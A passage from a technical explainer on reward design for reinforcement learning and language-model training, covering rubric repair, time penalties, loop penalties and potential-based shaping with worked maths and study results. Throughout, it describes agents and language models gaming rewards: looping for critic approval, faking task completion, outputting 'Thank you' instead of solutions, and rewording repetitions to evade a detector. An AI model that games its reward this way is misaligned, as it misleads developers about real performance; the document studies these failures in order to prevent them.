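Across nine sets of paired answers, the repaired rubrics gave the better answer the higher score 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written in one attempt and 74.0% for the best competing method. When the model only described possible flaws instead of writing actual flawed answers, accuracy fell to 71.7%. The improvement didn't come from making rubrics much longer, since the average number of criteria on one benchmark rose only from 4.36 to 4.66.

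Yang and colleagues then trained three models with different rubrics. The table shows how often each model's answers beat a reference model's on AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length.

| Model | Before training | One-attempt rubrics | Best competing rubrics | RubricArmor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.6% | 18.2% | 22.8% | 24.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.9% | 30.2% | 32.4% | 33.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 40.0% | 41.7% | 42.2% | 42.4% |

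RubricArmor came first for all three models, though by only 0.3 points for Qwen3-4B. On the hard part of HealthBench, it also improved accuracy, communication and three other qualities, while training with each of the other rubrics made at least one model worse in some respect.

Yang and colleagues describe the length-adjusted results as indirect evidence that RubricArmor reduces exploitation, but they didn't track the training reward against a stronger judge over time. They also trained for only about 47 updates (2,000 questions, in batches of 128, with three passes through the data). In the Rubric Dropout experiments, quality didn't start to fall until after about 200 steps. Batch sizes and models differed, so the step counts aren't directly comparable, but RubricArmor's training may have ended before serious exploitation would have begun.

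The repair also depends on which flawed answers the language model generates. The same underlying model wrote these answers, confirmed the flaws and revised the criteria, so a weakness it doesn't detect can survive every round. Even a complete rubric needs a judge that applies it correctly. RubricArmor makes the rubric easier to apply by writing the facts the judge needs into each criterion, and its rubrics improved accuracy with all five alternative judges that Yang and colleagues tried. But a policy can still exploit a judge that gives credit for a required fact the response never states.

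## Do time penalties and penalty-only rewards make the agent finish?

Repairing a rubric or retraining a judge takes more work for each new exploit. A developer can instead leave the critic unchanged and make further steps less rewarding. A *time penalty* subtracts a fixed amount from the reward on each step. A *penalty-only* reward keeps the critic's negative scores and discards its positive ones, so a step can lose reward but never gain any. Either method can stop an agent from collecting approval indefinitely, but it can also teach the agent to give up.

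### How large the penalty has to be

Suppose the robot at the open door earns a bonus of *b* for each step it stays, and the developer subtracts a penalty of *c*. Staying for ever is then worth (*b* − *c*)/(1−γ), so leaving for a reward of *G* is better when

$$\frac{b-c}{1-\gamma} < G, \qquad \text{or} \qquad c > b-(1-\gamma)G$$

With γ = 0.99, *G* = 1 and a bonus of 0.05, any penalty above 0.04 is enough.

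The *b* in this formula is the largest bonus the robot can keep collecting, not the average. Suppose the critic gives 0.05 on a typical step but 0.2 per step while the robot holds the key up to the camera. With a penalty of 0.06, the robot loses reward on a typical step but still earns 0.14 per step by holding up the key, or 14 in total if it never stops. Training will push the robot towards that pose, so the penalty has to exceed 0.19. If a bonus takes several steps to earn again, the developer can average it over those steps, which is why 0.06 was enough against a bonus of 0.2 every four steps. A developer who doesn't know which loops the agent might find has to use the critic's highest possible score as *b*.

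Even feedback that is negative on average may leave a reward model with a positive circuit. In Knox and Stone's grid experiment, the only models without one came from trainers whose rewards added up to less than 63% of their punishments.

### How a cost per step can help the search

A time penalty can also help an agent find the goal. Koenig and Simmons studied this for Q-learning in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (1996). Q-learning is an algorithm that estimates the future reward of each action in each state and picks the action with the highest estimate. If the estimates start at zero and only the goal gives a reward, they all stay at zero until the agent first reaches the goal. Until then the agent wanders at random, and the average number of actions it needs to reach the goal can grow exponentially with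 the number of states.

If every action gives a reward of -1, an action's estimated value falls as soon as the agent tries it, so the agent prefers actions it hasn't tried. *Goal-Directed Acting with Incomplete Information* (Koenig, 1997) shows that the number of actions the agent takes to reach the goal then grows at most with the cube of the number of states. The proof assumes that an action in a given state always has the same result. Optimistic initial estimates give the same benefit without a penalty.

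In *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave agents −1 on every step until they reached the goal, and no other reward. These agents learned better policies than agents with detailed rewards for progress, and could outscore them even when measured by the detailed rewards. Four types of real robot learned to act from camera images this way within two to three hours. How often the untrained policy reached the goal by chance reliably predicted whether training would succeed. If an untrained policy almost never reaches the goal, a constant penalty doesn't indicate where the goal is, and the developer may still need a critic.

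### When quitting beats finishing

In both of these studies, the agent could end its costs only by reaching the goal. Now suppose the robot can also end the episode by rolling off a ledge, which costs nothing. If the door is *T* steps away and each step has a net cost of *k* = *c* − *b*, going to the door is worthwhile only if

$$\gamma^T G > k\,\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad T < \frac{\ln\!\left(1+(1-\gamma)G/k\right)}{-\ln\gamma}$$

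The table shows the most distant goal worth pursuing when γ = 0.99 and *G* = 1.

| Net cost per step | Most distant goal worth pursuing |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 238 steps |
| 0.005 | 109 steps |
| 0.01 | 68 steps |
| 0.02 | 40 steps |
| 0.05 | 18 steps |
| 0.15 | 6 steps |

A penalty large enough to prevent loitering can therefore make the agent quit. To stop the robot from holding up the key, the developer might set the penalty at 0.2. Ordinary work earns 0.05, so each step towards the door has a net reward of −0.15, and the robot gives up on any door more than six steps away. For the robot to go to a door 20 steps away, the developer would have to raise the reward for leaving to more than 3.3. A larger reward for finishing reduces both problems, but it requires a reliable check that the agent has finished, because an agent that fakes finishing would collect the reward too.

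The developer can also penalize the agent for failing. If the penalty for rolling off the ledge is at least *k*/(1−γ), which is 2 when *k* is 0.02, quitting is never better than carrying on, even for a robot that never finds the door. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for High Level Character Control* (2020) describes a reward with a similar balance. A simulated character earned 1 for reaching its target, lost 0.0005 per step, and lost 1 for leaving the training area, which ended the episode. The developers set the step penalty close to 1 divided by the number of steps, so the character lost about as much by wandering for a whole episode as by leaving. However, a step penalty that small would cancel only a tiny bonus from a critic.

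Some failures leave the agent stuck without ending the episode. Koenig and Liu (2002), in *The Interaction of Representations and Planning Objectives for Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks*, considered traps such as staircases for indoor robots. If every action carries a penalty and there is no discounting, being stuck forever adds up to an infinite penalty, so saving time can never justify that risk. The plan with the highest expected reward is therefore guaranteed to reach the goal, if any plan can.

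This guarantee no longer holds with discounting. At γ = 0.99, a penalty of 1 per step adds up to only 100, even if it continues forever. Suppose a safe route takes 100 steps, while a shortcut takes 10 but leaves the robot permanently stuck one time in five. The total penalty is about 63 for the safe route and about 28 on average for the shortcut, so the robot is better off taking the shortcut.

### Crashing or staying parked

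Setting the penalty for failure is difficult in practice. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined nine published reward functions for self-driving cars. They calculated the return under each one for a car that stays parked and for a car that drives successfully until it crashes halfway to its destination. Under seven of the nine, the car that crashed got the higher return.

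These calculations show that the penalty for crashing was too small compared with the other rewards and penalties in those seven functions. They aren't evidence that cars crashed to escape the other penalties, because they weren't based on observations of trained agents.

Knox and colleagues also calculated how much risk each function would accept. Driving and staying parked are equally good when

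$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

where *p* is the probability of a successful trip. If staying parked is worth 0, a successful trip 10 and a crash −100, this happens at *p* = 0.91. A car that crashed on one trip in twelve would therefore still earn more by driving than by staying parked. None of the nine functions required safer driving than Knox and colleagues' estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17, although one of them was for a racing game. The strictest would have accepted about 2,000 times as many crashes per kilometre as that estimate.

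Raising the collision penalty can cause a different failure. An agent that still drives badly may correctly learn that staying parked is better, and then never get the practice it needs to improve. A time penalty would make parking less attractive, but it would also give the agent a reason to end the episode by crashing. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a policy that already drives fairly well, or with a small collision penalty that rises to its full value as the driving improves.

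### Negative and neutral rewards in imitation learning

Jena and colleagues tested a pure time penalty on the five grid puzzles from their imitation experiments. They fixed the discriminator's output *D* at 0.5, so the reward, ln *D*, was −0.693 on every step and contained no information about the expert. They also tested the same reward formula with a trained discriminator, which gives a penalty-only critic because ln *D* is always negative. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded and repeats the neutral reward's results for comparison.

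| Puzzle | Constant penalty | Penalty-only critic | Neutral reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DoorKey | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GoToDoor | 0.38 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| RedBlueDoors | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| DistShift | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.97 |

The constant penalty was enough in Empty, where the only way to end the episode is to reach the goal. With the same constant made positive, agents failed every attempt at all five puzzles. In RedBlueDoors, where opening the blue door too early ends the episode, the constant penalty never produced a success. In GoToDoor, the agent tended to open the nearest of the four doors. (The paper's text gives its success rate as 0.25, the rate expected by chance, while its table gives 0.38.)

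Training the discriminator helped in every puzzle except Empty, where the agent already succeeded every time. So a penalty-only critic can overcome much of the incentive to quit if it detects wrong endings and penalises them heavily enough.

The neutral reward, ln *D* − ln(1−*D*), is meant to remove both the incentive to loop and the incentive to quit. Jena and colleagues' argument assumes an ideal discriminator that gives 1 for every expert action and −1 for every other action. Consider an agent that has followed the expert up to the last step, with γ = 0.99. If it finishes, it earns 1. If it ends the episode the wrong way, it gets −1. If it loops for ever, alternating between wrong and right actions, its total is

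$$-1+\gamma-\gamma^2+\cdots = -\frac{1}{1+\gamma} \approx -0.50$$

Finishing is best whatever the discount factor. But a real discriminator's positive and negative rewards may not balance. If it gave 2 for the right action and −1 for the wrong one, the loop would earn a positive total again. The argument also starts with an agent that has imitated the expert almost to the end, so it doesn't rule out quitting early in training. Such quitting could explain the neutral reward's poor results on some of Wang's walking robots.

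Its lead over the penalty-only critic is also uncertain. Jena and colleagues ran each method three times and recorded 20 attempts per run, so the difference in GoToDoor is about two attempts out of 60. The difference in DistShift, about seven attempts, is more convincing.

### Undeserved praise and wrongful blame

A developer can make any critic with a maximum score penalty-only by subtracting that score from every reward, which is the same as adding a time penalty equal to the largest bonus. If the critic scores steps from 0 to 1, a good step that scores 0.95 then receives -0.05, and the penalties over a long run of good steps may add up to more than the steps are worth. Clip, the remedy for step graders, avoids this by giving zero reward to every step that scores above a threshold.

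Under either method, an agent can't increase its return by repeating a useless action that the critic wrongly approves, because each repetition earns zero at best. But a false positive can still help the agent avoid penalties. If the critic penalises the robot for fumbling with the key and can't see it behind the cupboard, the robot is penalised less for hiding than for attempting the task. If the critic also determines when the task is finished, the agent can still end the penalties early by faking completion.

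Mistaken penalties matter more when rewards are penalty-only. Suppose a critic penalises 5% of correct steps by 0.5 each. An agent that makes no mistakes still loses an average of 0.025 per step. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 for finishing, it does better to quit if the goal is more than 33 steps away. The problem is worse on longer tasks because the critic has more chances to make a mistake, while an agent that does almost nothing avoids nearly all of these penalties. PURE's models did something similar when they wrote "Thank you" instead of a solution.

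Huang and colleagues found that missed successes did little harm when the agent had a novelty bonus to guide it, but this may not hold for penalty-only critics. In their experiments, a missed success earned nothing extra, so the agent could still discover that the action was useful. If a miss carries a penalty, the agent may learn to avoid the action before it finds out where it leads. This risk is especially high for unfamiliar actions when the critic has learned from expert behaviour. Mistaken penalties are also harder for a developer to notice than undeserved rewards, because the agent stops taking the penalised action and so produces fewer examples to inspect.

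Knox and Stone considered making all human feedback negative and rejected the idea. All-negative feedback would remove every loop with a positive total reward, but it would work only if the developer already knew that every way of ending the episode was a success. It would also prevent the trainer from deciding which endings are good.

### Penalties aimed at loops

A developer can penalise the loop instead of every step. If the robot loses 0.2 reward each time it sets the key down, lifting the key again only recovers what it lost. A robot that picks up the key once and leaves with it receives no penalty.

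A judge may have to detect circular reasoning in a language model's solutions. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* uses a judge to grade attempts at a single competition problem. The judge subtracts 0.3 for circular reasoning in a wrong solution and gives partial credit for five milestones, worth 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25. Each milestone counts only once, so repeating a step shouldn't earn its credit again. The later milestones are worth more so that the model doesn't settle for the easy early ones. A correct answer earns 1 regardless of the steps.

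Because the total can't fall below zero, a wrong solution that reaches only the first three milestones can lose at most 0.20. But for the same reason, a failed attempt never scores less than a blank response, so the model gains nothing by giving up.

Before training, the model solved the problem in 3.9% of attempts. Training raised this to 10.2% when only the correct answer earned a reward and to 92.2% with the milestones and penalties. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loop penalty, and such detailed milestones would be hard to write for thousands of problems.

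The same study used a related penalty when it trained models to produce an exact film quotation. Extra words lowered the reward for a correct response, but never below 0.5, while a response without the quotation earned zero. The penalty therefore encouraged brevity without rewarding the model for stopping before it produced the quotation.

Targeted penalties avoid punishing honest work only if the detector is accurate. The agent can also learn to avoid detection, as Cheng and colleagues' model did by rewording its repetitions.

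### When a time limit is simpler

A limit of *N* steps caps the total an agent can collect without finishing. If the largest sustainable bonus is *b* and there is no discounting, finishing is always better than never finishing when

$$bN < G$$

With a bonus of 0.02 per step, a limit of 40 steps and a reward of 1 for finishing, an agent that never finishes collects at most 0.8. The agent may still wait until the last moment to finish. If a late finish is acceptable, the limit is simpler than a penalty and doesn't encourage the agent to quit. The limit is much less useful when the critic gives large bonuses. With a bonus of 0.2 per step, it would have to be under five steps to keep the total bonus below the reward for finishing.

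A developer can also combine a time limit with a penalty. *Reinforcement Learning via Reasoning from Demonstration* (2020) describes a standard test task in which a taxi must pick up and drop off a passenger on a five-by-five grid. Each action gives a reward of -1, completing the trip gives 20, and an unfinished episode ends after 200 actions. The penalty encourages a short route, and the limit stops the taxi from driving around indefinitely. The penalty doesn't encourage quitting because the taxi can't end the episode early by failing.

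If a critic scores only the finished result, a time limit is usually enough to keep attempts from running too long. But the limit has to be long enough for an untrained agent to reach the goal occasionally. If it cuts off every early attempt, the agent never receives the reward for finishing and can't learn from it.

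## What does potential-based shaping guarantee?

A penalty for setting the key down removes the gain from one loop. Potential-based shaping does this for every loop, without anyone having to find the loops first. Each state *s* has a score Φ(*s*), called its *potential*. When the agent moves from *s* to *s*′, it receives the task reward plus

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that adding *F* doesn't change which policies are optimal. This holds for any potentials, even very inaccurate ones, so a developer could take them from an unreliable critic. But the theorem has conditions, and it doesn't guarantee that training will find an optimal policy.

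### Why every loop cancels

Suppose the agent passes through the states *s*₀, *s*₁ and so on up to *sₙ*. Its discounted shaping rewards add up to

$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big]+\gamma\big[\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)\big]+\cdots = \gamma^n\Phi(s_n)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The agent gains γΦ(*s*₁) on entering *s*₁ and loses the same discounted amount on leaving it. The same happens at every later state except the last, so only −Φ(*s*₀) and γ*ⁿ*Φ(*sₙ*) remain. The agent can't influence Φ(*s*₀), because it is already in that state before it chooses an action. If the task never ends, γ*ⁿ*Φ(*sₙ*) shrinks to zero as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. If the episode ends, the term is zero as long as the final state has a potential of zero.

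Every policy's expected return from a given starting state therefore changes by the same amount, −Φ(*s*₀). As Klassen points out, this means near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal. For example, a policy whose return was 0.1 below the best is still 0.1 below it.

If state A has a potential of 0, state B has a potential of 0.5, and γ is 0.99, moving from A to B earns 0.99 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.495. Moving back earns 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, which is discounted to −0.495 because it comes one step later. The loop therefore earns nothing, however often the robot repeats it. Waiting at B doesn't help either. Each step there earns −0.005, and if the robot stays forever, the discounted penalties cancel the 0.495 it received on arrival.

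The same fix works for Klassen's row of positions, where a bonus of 3 for each forward move let the agent gain reward by going back and forth. With potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the row and no discounting, a forward move still gives a reward of 2, but a backward move now gives −4. A round trip totals −2, as it did before the developer added the bonus.

*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) notes that the discount factor in *F* has to match the one in the return. If a developer leaves it out and uses Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*), the robot receives 0.5 for entering B and no penalty for waiting there, so it can keep the 0.5 by never leaving.

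### Are other bonuses always harmful?

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. For any added reward that isn't potential-based, there is some task in which it would mislead the agent, though it may be harmless in others. Such rewards "may yield suboptimal policies unless further assumptions are made" about the environment.

Suppose the robot gets a bonus of 0.005 for every step it stays in the room, with γ = 0.99. If leaving is worth 1, the break-even bonus is 0.01, so leaving at once is still best. If leaving is worth only 0.4, the break-even bonus is 0.004, and the robot gains more by staying. A developer who knows the size of the task reward can use such a bonus safely. Potentials are needed only for a guarantee that holds without that knowledge.

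In their 2025 paper on action-dependent shaping, Forbes and colleagues proved that in any non-trivial environment, some harmless shaping rewards can't be written as differences in potential. They used this result to design ADOPS, one of the conversion methods described below.

### Why the final potential must be zero

The original theorem covered tasks that never end or that end in a single absorbing state. In many tasks, the agent's actions determine which of several endings it reaches. If those endings have different potentials, the term γ*ⁿ*Φ(*sₙ*) no longer changes every return equally.

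*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two endings. The bad ending gives no task reward but has a potential of 1,000, while the good one gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. From a state with zero potential, the agent receives 1,000γ for moving to the bad ending and 100 + 10γ for moving to the good one. At γ = 0.99, these come to 990 and 109.9, and the agent gains more by failing at any discount factor above about 0.10. A critic could make this kind of mistake by, for example, giving a high progress score to a robot that had rolled off a ledge right beside the door.

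The fix is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode stops, including at a step limit. The same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that continue past it. Omitting the shaping reward on the last move isn't enough, because the agent's total reward would then still include the potential of the second-to-last state.

This condition also explains why a constant bonus can stop an agent from finishing. At γ = 0.99, a bonus of 0.02 per step is potential-based if every state has a potential of −2, because 0.99 × (−2) + 2 = 0.02. But the final state needs a potential of zero, so the last move must earn a reward of 2, which equals the discounted total the robot would collect by staying forever. An ordinary constant bonus omits this final reward. Kostrikov and colleagues' fix for imitation learning, which scores the absorbing state, adds a similar one-time reward.

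### Potentials that change during training

A learned critic may change while the agent trains. According to Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, Devlin and Kudenko extended the theorem to potentials that depend on time:

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s',t') - \Phi(s,t)$$

Here *t* and *t*′ are the times when the agent reached the two states. The agent must lose the same amount on leaving a state as it gained on arriving. Suppose the critic scored B at 0.5 when the robot arrived, and retraining lowers the score to 0.3 before the robot leaves. The training code still has to subtract 0.5. If it subtracts only 0.3, the robot keeps the other 0.2, ignoring discounting.

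Potentials can also depend on everything that has happened so far in the episode. This matters for language models, whose state includes all the text they have written.

Algorithms that store past experience and learn from it repeatedly may mix rewards based on old and new potentials. Bahrpeyma lists both stored experience and reward normalisation among the parts of modern training systems that affect whether the guarantees still hold.

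### What the theorem doesn't say about training

Two potential functions can leave the same policies optimal but make learning very different. Ideally, the potential of a state is the best return the agent can get from there. Suppose the only reward is 1 for leaving the room and γ is 0.99. The ideal potentials are then 1 when the robot is one step from leaving, 0.99 at two steps and 0.98 at three. If the robot is two steps away, moving closer gives a shaping reward of zero, and moving back gives about −0.02. The robot can therefore detect a mistake immediately, without waiting for the episode to end.

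A potential that rises in the wrong direction draws the agent away from the door at first. The best policy stays the same, but the agent may not find it before training stops.

Large potentials can also temporarily discourage an agent from reaching the goal. If the potential just before the goal is 5 and finishing earns 1, the last move has a reward of 1 − 5 = −4. That penalty cancels gains from earlier in the episode, so the total is correct, but the agent may avoid the goal until it learns how the rewards add up.

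With language models, the effect of shaping depends on how the training algorithm assigns credit. GRPO usually compares only total rewards within a group of answers to the same prompt. Undiscounted shaping changes each of these totals by the same amount, −Φ(*s*₀), which GRPO removes when it subtracts the group's average, so the potentials have no effect.

The shaping rewards do have an effect if the algorithm credits each step with the rewards that follow it. If a correct answer is worth 1, a step taken from a state with a potential of 0.2 gets a credit of 0.8, and one taken from a state with a potential of 0.9 gets 0.1. Steps taken when success still looked unlikely therefore get more credit.

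*TACO* (2026) uses potentials to train agents that call tools. The potential is 1 if the model would answer correctly when asked at that point and 0 if not, so a tool call earns a reward when it turns a wrong answer into a right one. But the training code applies this signal to whole attempts and rescales it as GRPO does, so the paper uses the theorem to justify the form of the reward, not as a guarantee for the full training system. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) also uses the theorem only as a model of how to credit individual steps well, because the ideal potentials for a mathematical proof are unknown.

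The theorem also does not protect against flaws in the task reward. If an agent can collect the reward for leaving by taking a false exit, that exit remains as attractive as it was before shaping.

### When the critic is the only reward

If there is no task reward and the final potential is zero, every policy from a given start has the same return, −Φ(*s*₀), so every policy is optimal. Because potential-based shaping prevents the critic's rewards from changing which policies are optimal, those rewards can't define a task by themselves.

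If the final potential isn't zero, the agent can still learn from the shaping reward. Without discounting, this reward adds up to the potential of the last state minus that of the first. Looping therefore earns nothing, but the agent gains by ending in a state that the critic rates highly, even if the rating is a false positive. The same problem arises when a judge scores only the finished result.

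*Enhancing Reinforcement Learning with Error-Prone Language Models* (Lin, 2025) tested a reward of this kind. A language model ranked pairs of states by how close they were to the goal, a smaller model learned a score for each state from these rankings, and the agent received the change in score as its main reward. In grid puzzles with up to two locked doors, GPT-4 ranked 98% to 100% of the pairs correctly, compared with 54% to 69% for Llama-3 8B. With rankings from GPT-4 or Llama-3 70B, agents learned faster from the change in score than from the score itself. With rankings from the weaker models, Mixtral and Llama-3 8B, agents failed on the puzzles with locked doors.

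Lin also tried asking the model to rank each pair of states several times. If the answers split evenly, the two states get nearly the same score, and moving between them earns almost nothing. In a simulation where each ranking was only 60% accurate, ten rankings per pair brought agents close to the best possible performance. The simulated errors were random, but a real model's errors may not be.

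Rewarding changes in score still required a small penalty per step to prevent reward hacking. This may be because Lin's formula leaves out the discount factor γ, which lets an agent gain a little reward from loops when training discounts later rewards.

### Subtracting the bonus at the end of the episode

Novelty bonuses and step scores usually aren't differences in potential. Forbes and colleagues note that a 2015 method for converting any ordinary reward into potential-based form was later proved wrong. It preserved the best choice for the first action of an episode, but not necessarily for later ones.

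Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation (PBIM), which Forbes, Gupta and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives the agent its bonuses as usual and takes them all back on the last step. If an episode has *N* steps and *Fₙ* is the bonus at step *n*, counting from zero, the last step's bonus becomes

$$F'_{N-1} = -\sum_{n=0}^{N-2}\gamma^{\,n+1-N}F_n$$

The powers of γ offset discounting, so an episode's bonuses add up to exactly zero. At any point in the episode, the agent will eventually lose whatever bonuses it collects from then on. It will also lose the bonuses it has already collected, but no later action can change that amount. The proof requires that a bonus not depend on later actions, which is true of RND and most other novelty bonuses.

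PBIM helps only because agents learn imperfectly. An agent that fully understood the rewards would ignore the bonuses. Real agents quickly learn that exploring earns a bonus but take much longer to connect this with the penalty at the end. Forbes and colleagues describe this delay as an advantage because the agent can use the bonuses as hints before it learns that they are worthless.

The final penalty can also make the agent avoid states that come late in an episode, such as the goal. A normalised version therefore subtracts the average bonus at each step, so the bonuses and the final penalty both average around zero. Forbes and colleagues tested this version on DoorKey with a 1/*n* novelty bonus. The table shows how many steps the trained agents took to finish an episode and, in brackets, how long they had to train to reach that level.

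| Bonus weight and γ | No bonus | Plain bonus | Normalised PBIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 and 0.99 | 35.9 (2.95 million steps) | 37.3 (1.46 million) | 36.4 (1.67 million) |
| 0.02 and 0.995 | Didn't learn | 60.5 (2.88 million) | 51.8 (1.67 million) |
| 0.025 and 0.995 | Didn't learn | 62.0 (6.07 million) | 51.2 (1.26 million) |

At the smallest bonus weight, which rarely changed the best policy, the agent learned slightly faster with the plain bonus than with PBIM. At larger weights, it learned faster and found shorter routes with PBIM. Without normalisation, though, it learned nothing useful with PBIM at the two larger weights.

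In Forbes and colleagues' experiments, PBIM agents never scored a point in Montezuma's Revenge, where episodes are much longer. At γ = 0.99, cancelling a bonus of 0.5 from the first step requires a final penalty of about 1.4 in a 100-step episode, but about 11,500 in a 1,000-step episode. They ran each version only once, but the size of the penalties gives a clear explanation for the failure.

### Choosing when the agent repays

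Generalised reward matching (GRM) lets the developer choose when to take each bonus back:

$$F'_t = F_t - \sum_{i=0}^{t}\gamma^{\,i-t}F_i\,m_{t,i}$$

*m*ₜ,ᵢ is the share of the bonus from step *i* that GRM subtracts from the reward at step *t*. The shares for each bonus must add up to 1, and GRM can't subtract a bonus before the agent receives it. GRM is the same as PBIM if it subtracts everything on the last step, and the bonuses cancel out if it subtracts each one immediately. Forbes and colleagues proved that GRM can reproduce any potential-based shaping reward that preserves the optimal policies.

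Canceling a bonus one step later avoids enormous penalties, because a bonus of 0.2 then requires a penalty of only 0.2/0.99, or about 0.202. But it also gives the agent less time to benefit from the bonus. A one-step delay worked best in Montezuma's Revenge, but those agents still scored significantly lower than agents with the plain RND bonus.

### Correcting only harmful bonuses

Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Shaping (ADOPS) keeps separate estimates of future task reward and future bonuses. It changes a bonus only when the bonus would make the agent prefer the wrong action, so the bonuses don't have to cancel.

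Suppose the robot's current policy is expected to earn 0.6 in task reward and 0.1 in bonuses, a total of 0.7. Turning on a noisy television would lower the expected task reward to 0.5 but raise the expected bonuses to 0.4, for a total of 0.9. ADOPS subtracts slightly more than 0.2 from the bonus, so that turning on the television is just worse than following the current policy. If the expected bonuses from turning it on were only 0.15, the total would be 0.65, and ADOPS would not change the bonus. When an action is at least as good for the task, ADOPS can also raise its bonus so that the agent doesn't avoid it.

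The proof assumes accurate estimates and a learning algorithm that won't settle on a policy when a small change to it is clearly better. Because the estimates are poor early in training, a variant called ADOPES starts with the plain bonus and phases in the corrections. In Montezuma's Revenge, with 20 runs of each method, all the ADOPS variants scored higher on average than plain RND, and the improvement was statistically significant for ADOPES.

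### An audit of 84,000 solutions

In *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026) adapted both conversions to step graders. They examined about 84,000 recorded solutions to 5,750 questions rather than training a language model. Each step had a label of +1 if it was good and −1 if it was poor. For each question, they added the step rewards to the reward for a correct answer and checked which solutions had the highest total.

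Their version of GRM subtracts the solution's average step score from every step. Step scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.70, 0.85 and 0.90 average 0.86, so the rewards are 0.09, 0.04, −0.16, −0.01 and 0.04, which add up to zero. Their version of ADOPS compares each solution's step rewards with the most that any correct solution earned. It lowers the rewards of wrong solutions or raises those of correct ones until every correct solution earns more than every wrong one. The table gives each group as a share of all the solutions.

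| Step reward | Wrong answer, highest total | Correct answer, below the highest total |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 3.2% | 44.8% |
| Delta | 13.5% | 0.6% |
| GRM | 0% | 0% |
| ADOPS | 0% | 0% |

With raw scores, a correct solution could also lose to another correct solution with more good steps, so the 44.8% doesn't mean that wrong solutions usually won. But only 7.4% of the solutions were correct and had the highest total, so about 30% of the top-scoring solutions were wrong.

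Delta rewards each step with its own score minus the next one's, so these rewards add up to the score of the first step the model wrote, which can vary between solutions. In potential-based shaping, the term left over from the start is the potential of the question, which is the same for every solution. Delta can therefore give a wrong solution a higher total than a correct one. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. A wrong solution whose first step scores 1 has a total of 0 + 1 = 1, while a correct solution whose first step scores −1 has a total of 1 − 1 = 0.

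These reversals probably don't account for all of the 13.5%, since so few correct solutions lost. Other cases may come from questions with no correct solution on record, where every wrong solution with a good first step ties for the highest total. Ties also make Delta look worse than raw scores in the table, but a smaller share of its top-scoring solutions were wrong, about 21%.

GRM's zeros arise because each solution's step rewards add up to zero, so only the answer affects the total. But if a training algorithm uses only these totals, the step grader has no effect on training.

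Crediting each step with later rewards would make the grader's scores matter again, but it could also restore the incentive to pad. Suppose the model adds ten filler steps, each scoring 0.95, to the five-step solution. The average rises to 0.92, so each filler step earns 0.03, for a total of 0.30. The original steps lose 0.30 in total, but they come before the filler, so their loss wouldn't count against the decision to add it. The audit therefore can't show whether GRM would help a model learn.

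### Vision-language models as potentials

In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) tested whether a small, often mistaken vision-language model can still provide a useful potential. The model compared pairs of images of a simulated robot arm and chose the one it judged closer to the goal. A second model learned scores from these choices, and the training code converted the scores into potentials between 0 and 0.9. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 1, so the loss of potential at the end of an episode couldn't outweigh it. After each update to the scores, the code recalculated the shaping rewards in the stored experience.

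The vision-language model's labels were poor. Their accuracy ranged from 47.7% to 75.3% across seven tasks, and always choosing the same image position would have scored 49.5%. On four of the tasks, the model chose the second image more than 80% of the time, regardless of which image was there.

Agents still learned faster with shaping than with the task reward alone, though only slightly on the two tasks where accuracy was below 49.5%. Müller and Kudenko also added the learned scores directly to the task reward. This worked about as well as shaping on two of the five main tasks but interfered with learning on the other three.

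To isolate the effect of label quality, one experiment replaced the vision-language model with simulated labels of a chosen accuracy and trained 20 agents at each level on a door-opening task. More accurate labels generally led to faster learning. When every label was wrong, agents learned more slowly at first than those without shaping, but they still learned the task and eventually did better. Shaping may therefore help partly by making the robot move around more, whether or not the labels are accurate.

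### Giving up the guarantee to keep the signal

Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *World Potential Model*, used a general-purpose model, Qwen3-VL-32B, to judge the progress of language-model agents. The agents did household tasks in ALFWorld and science experiments in ScienceWorld, both text-based environments. For each task, the researchers drew up an ordered list of milestones from a single successful attempt. The model then identified the furthest milestone the agent had reached, which determined the potential. It chose the right milestone 86.7% of the time in ALFWorld and 70.0% in ScienceWorld.

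Zhao and colleagues deliberately stopped the potentials from cancelling. They calculated each shaping reward with γ but discounted later rewards by a smaller factor, γρ, where ρ is between 0 and 1. So an agent that makes progress early earns more than one that makes the same progress late, even if both succeed.

The drawback is that loops can become profitable again. With γ = 0.99 and, for illustration, ρ = 0.9, moving from A to B earns 0.495, while the loss on the way back counts as only 0.446. The robot gains about 0.05 on its first lap. Gains from later laps shrink quickly, so repeating the loop forever is worth only about 0.24, less than a task reward of 1 that the robot can easily reach.

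The table shows success rates, averaged over three training runs. Outcome-only training used GRPO with a reward only for completing the task.

| Model in training | ALFWorld, outcome only | ALFWorld, with potentials | ScienceWorld, outcome only | ScienceWorld, with potentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
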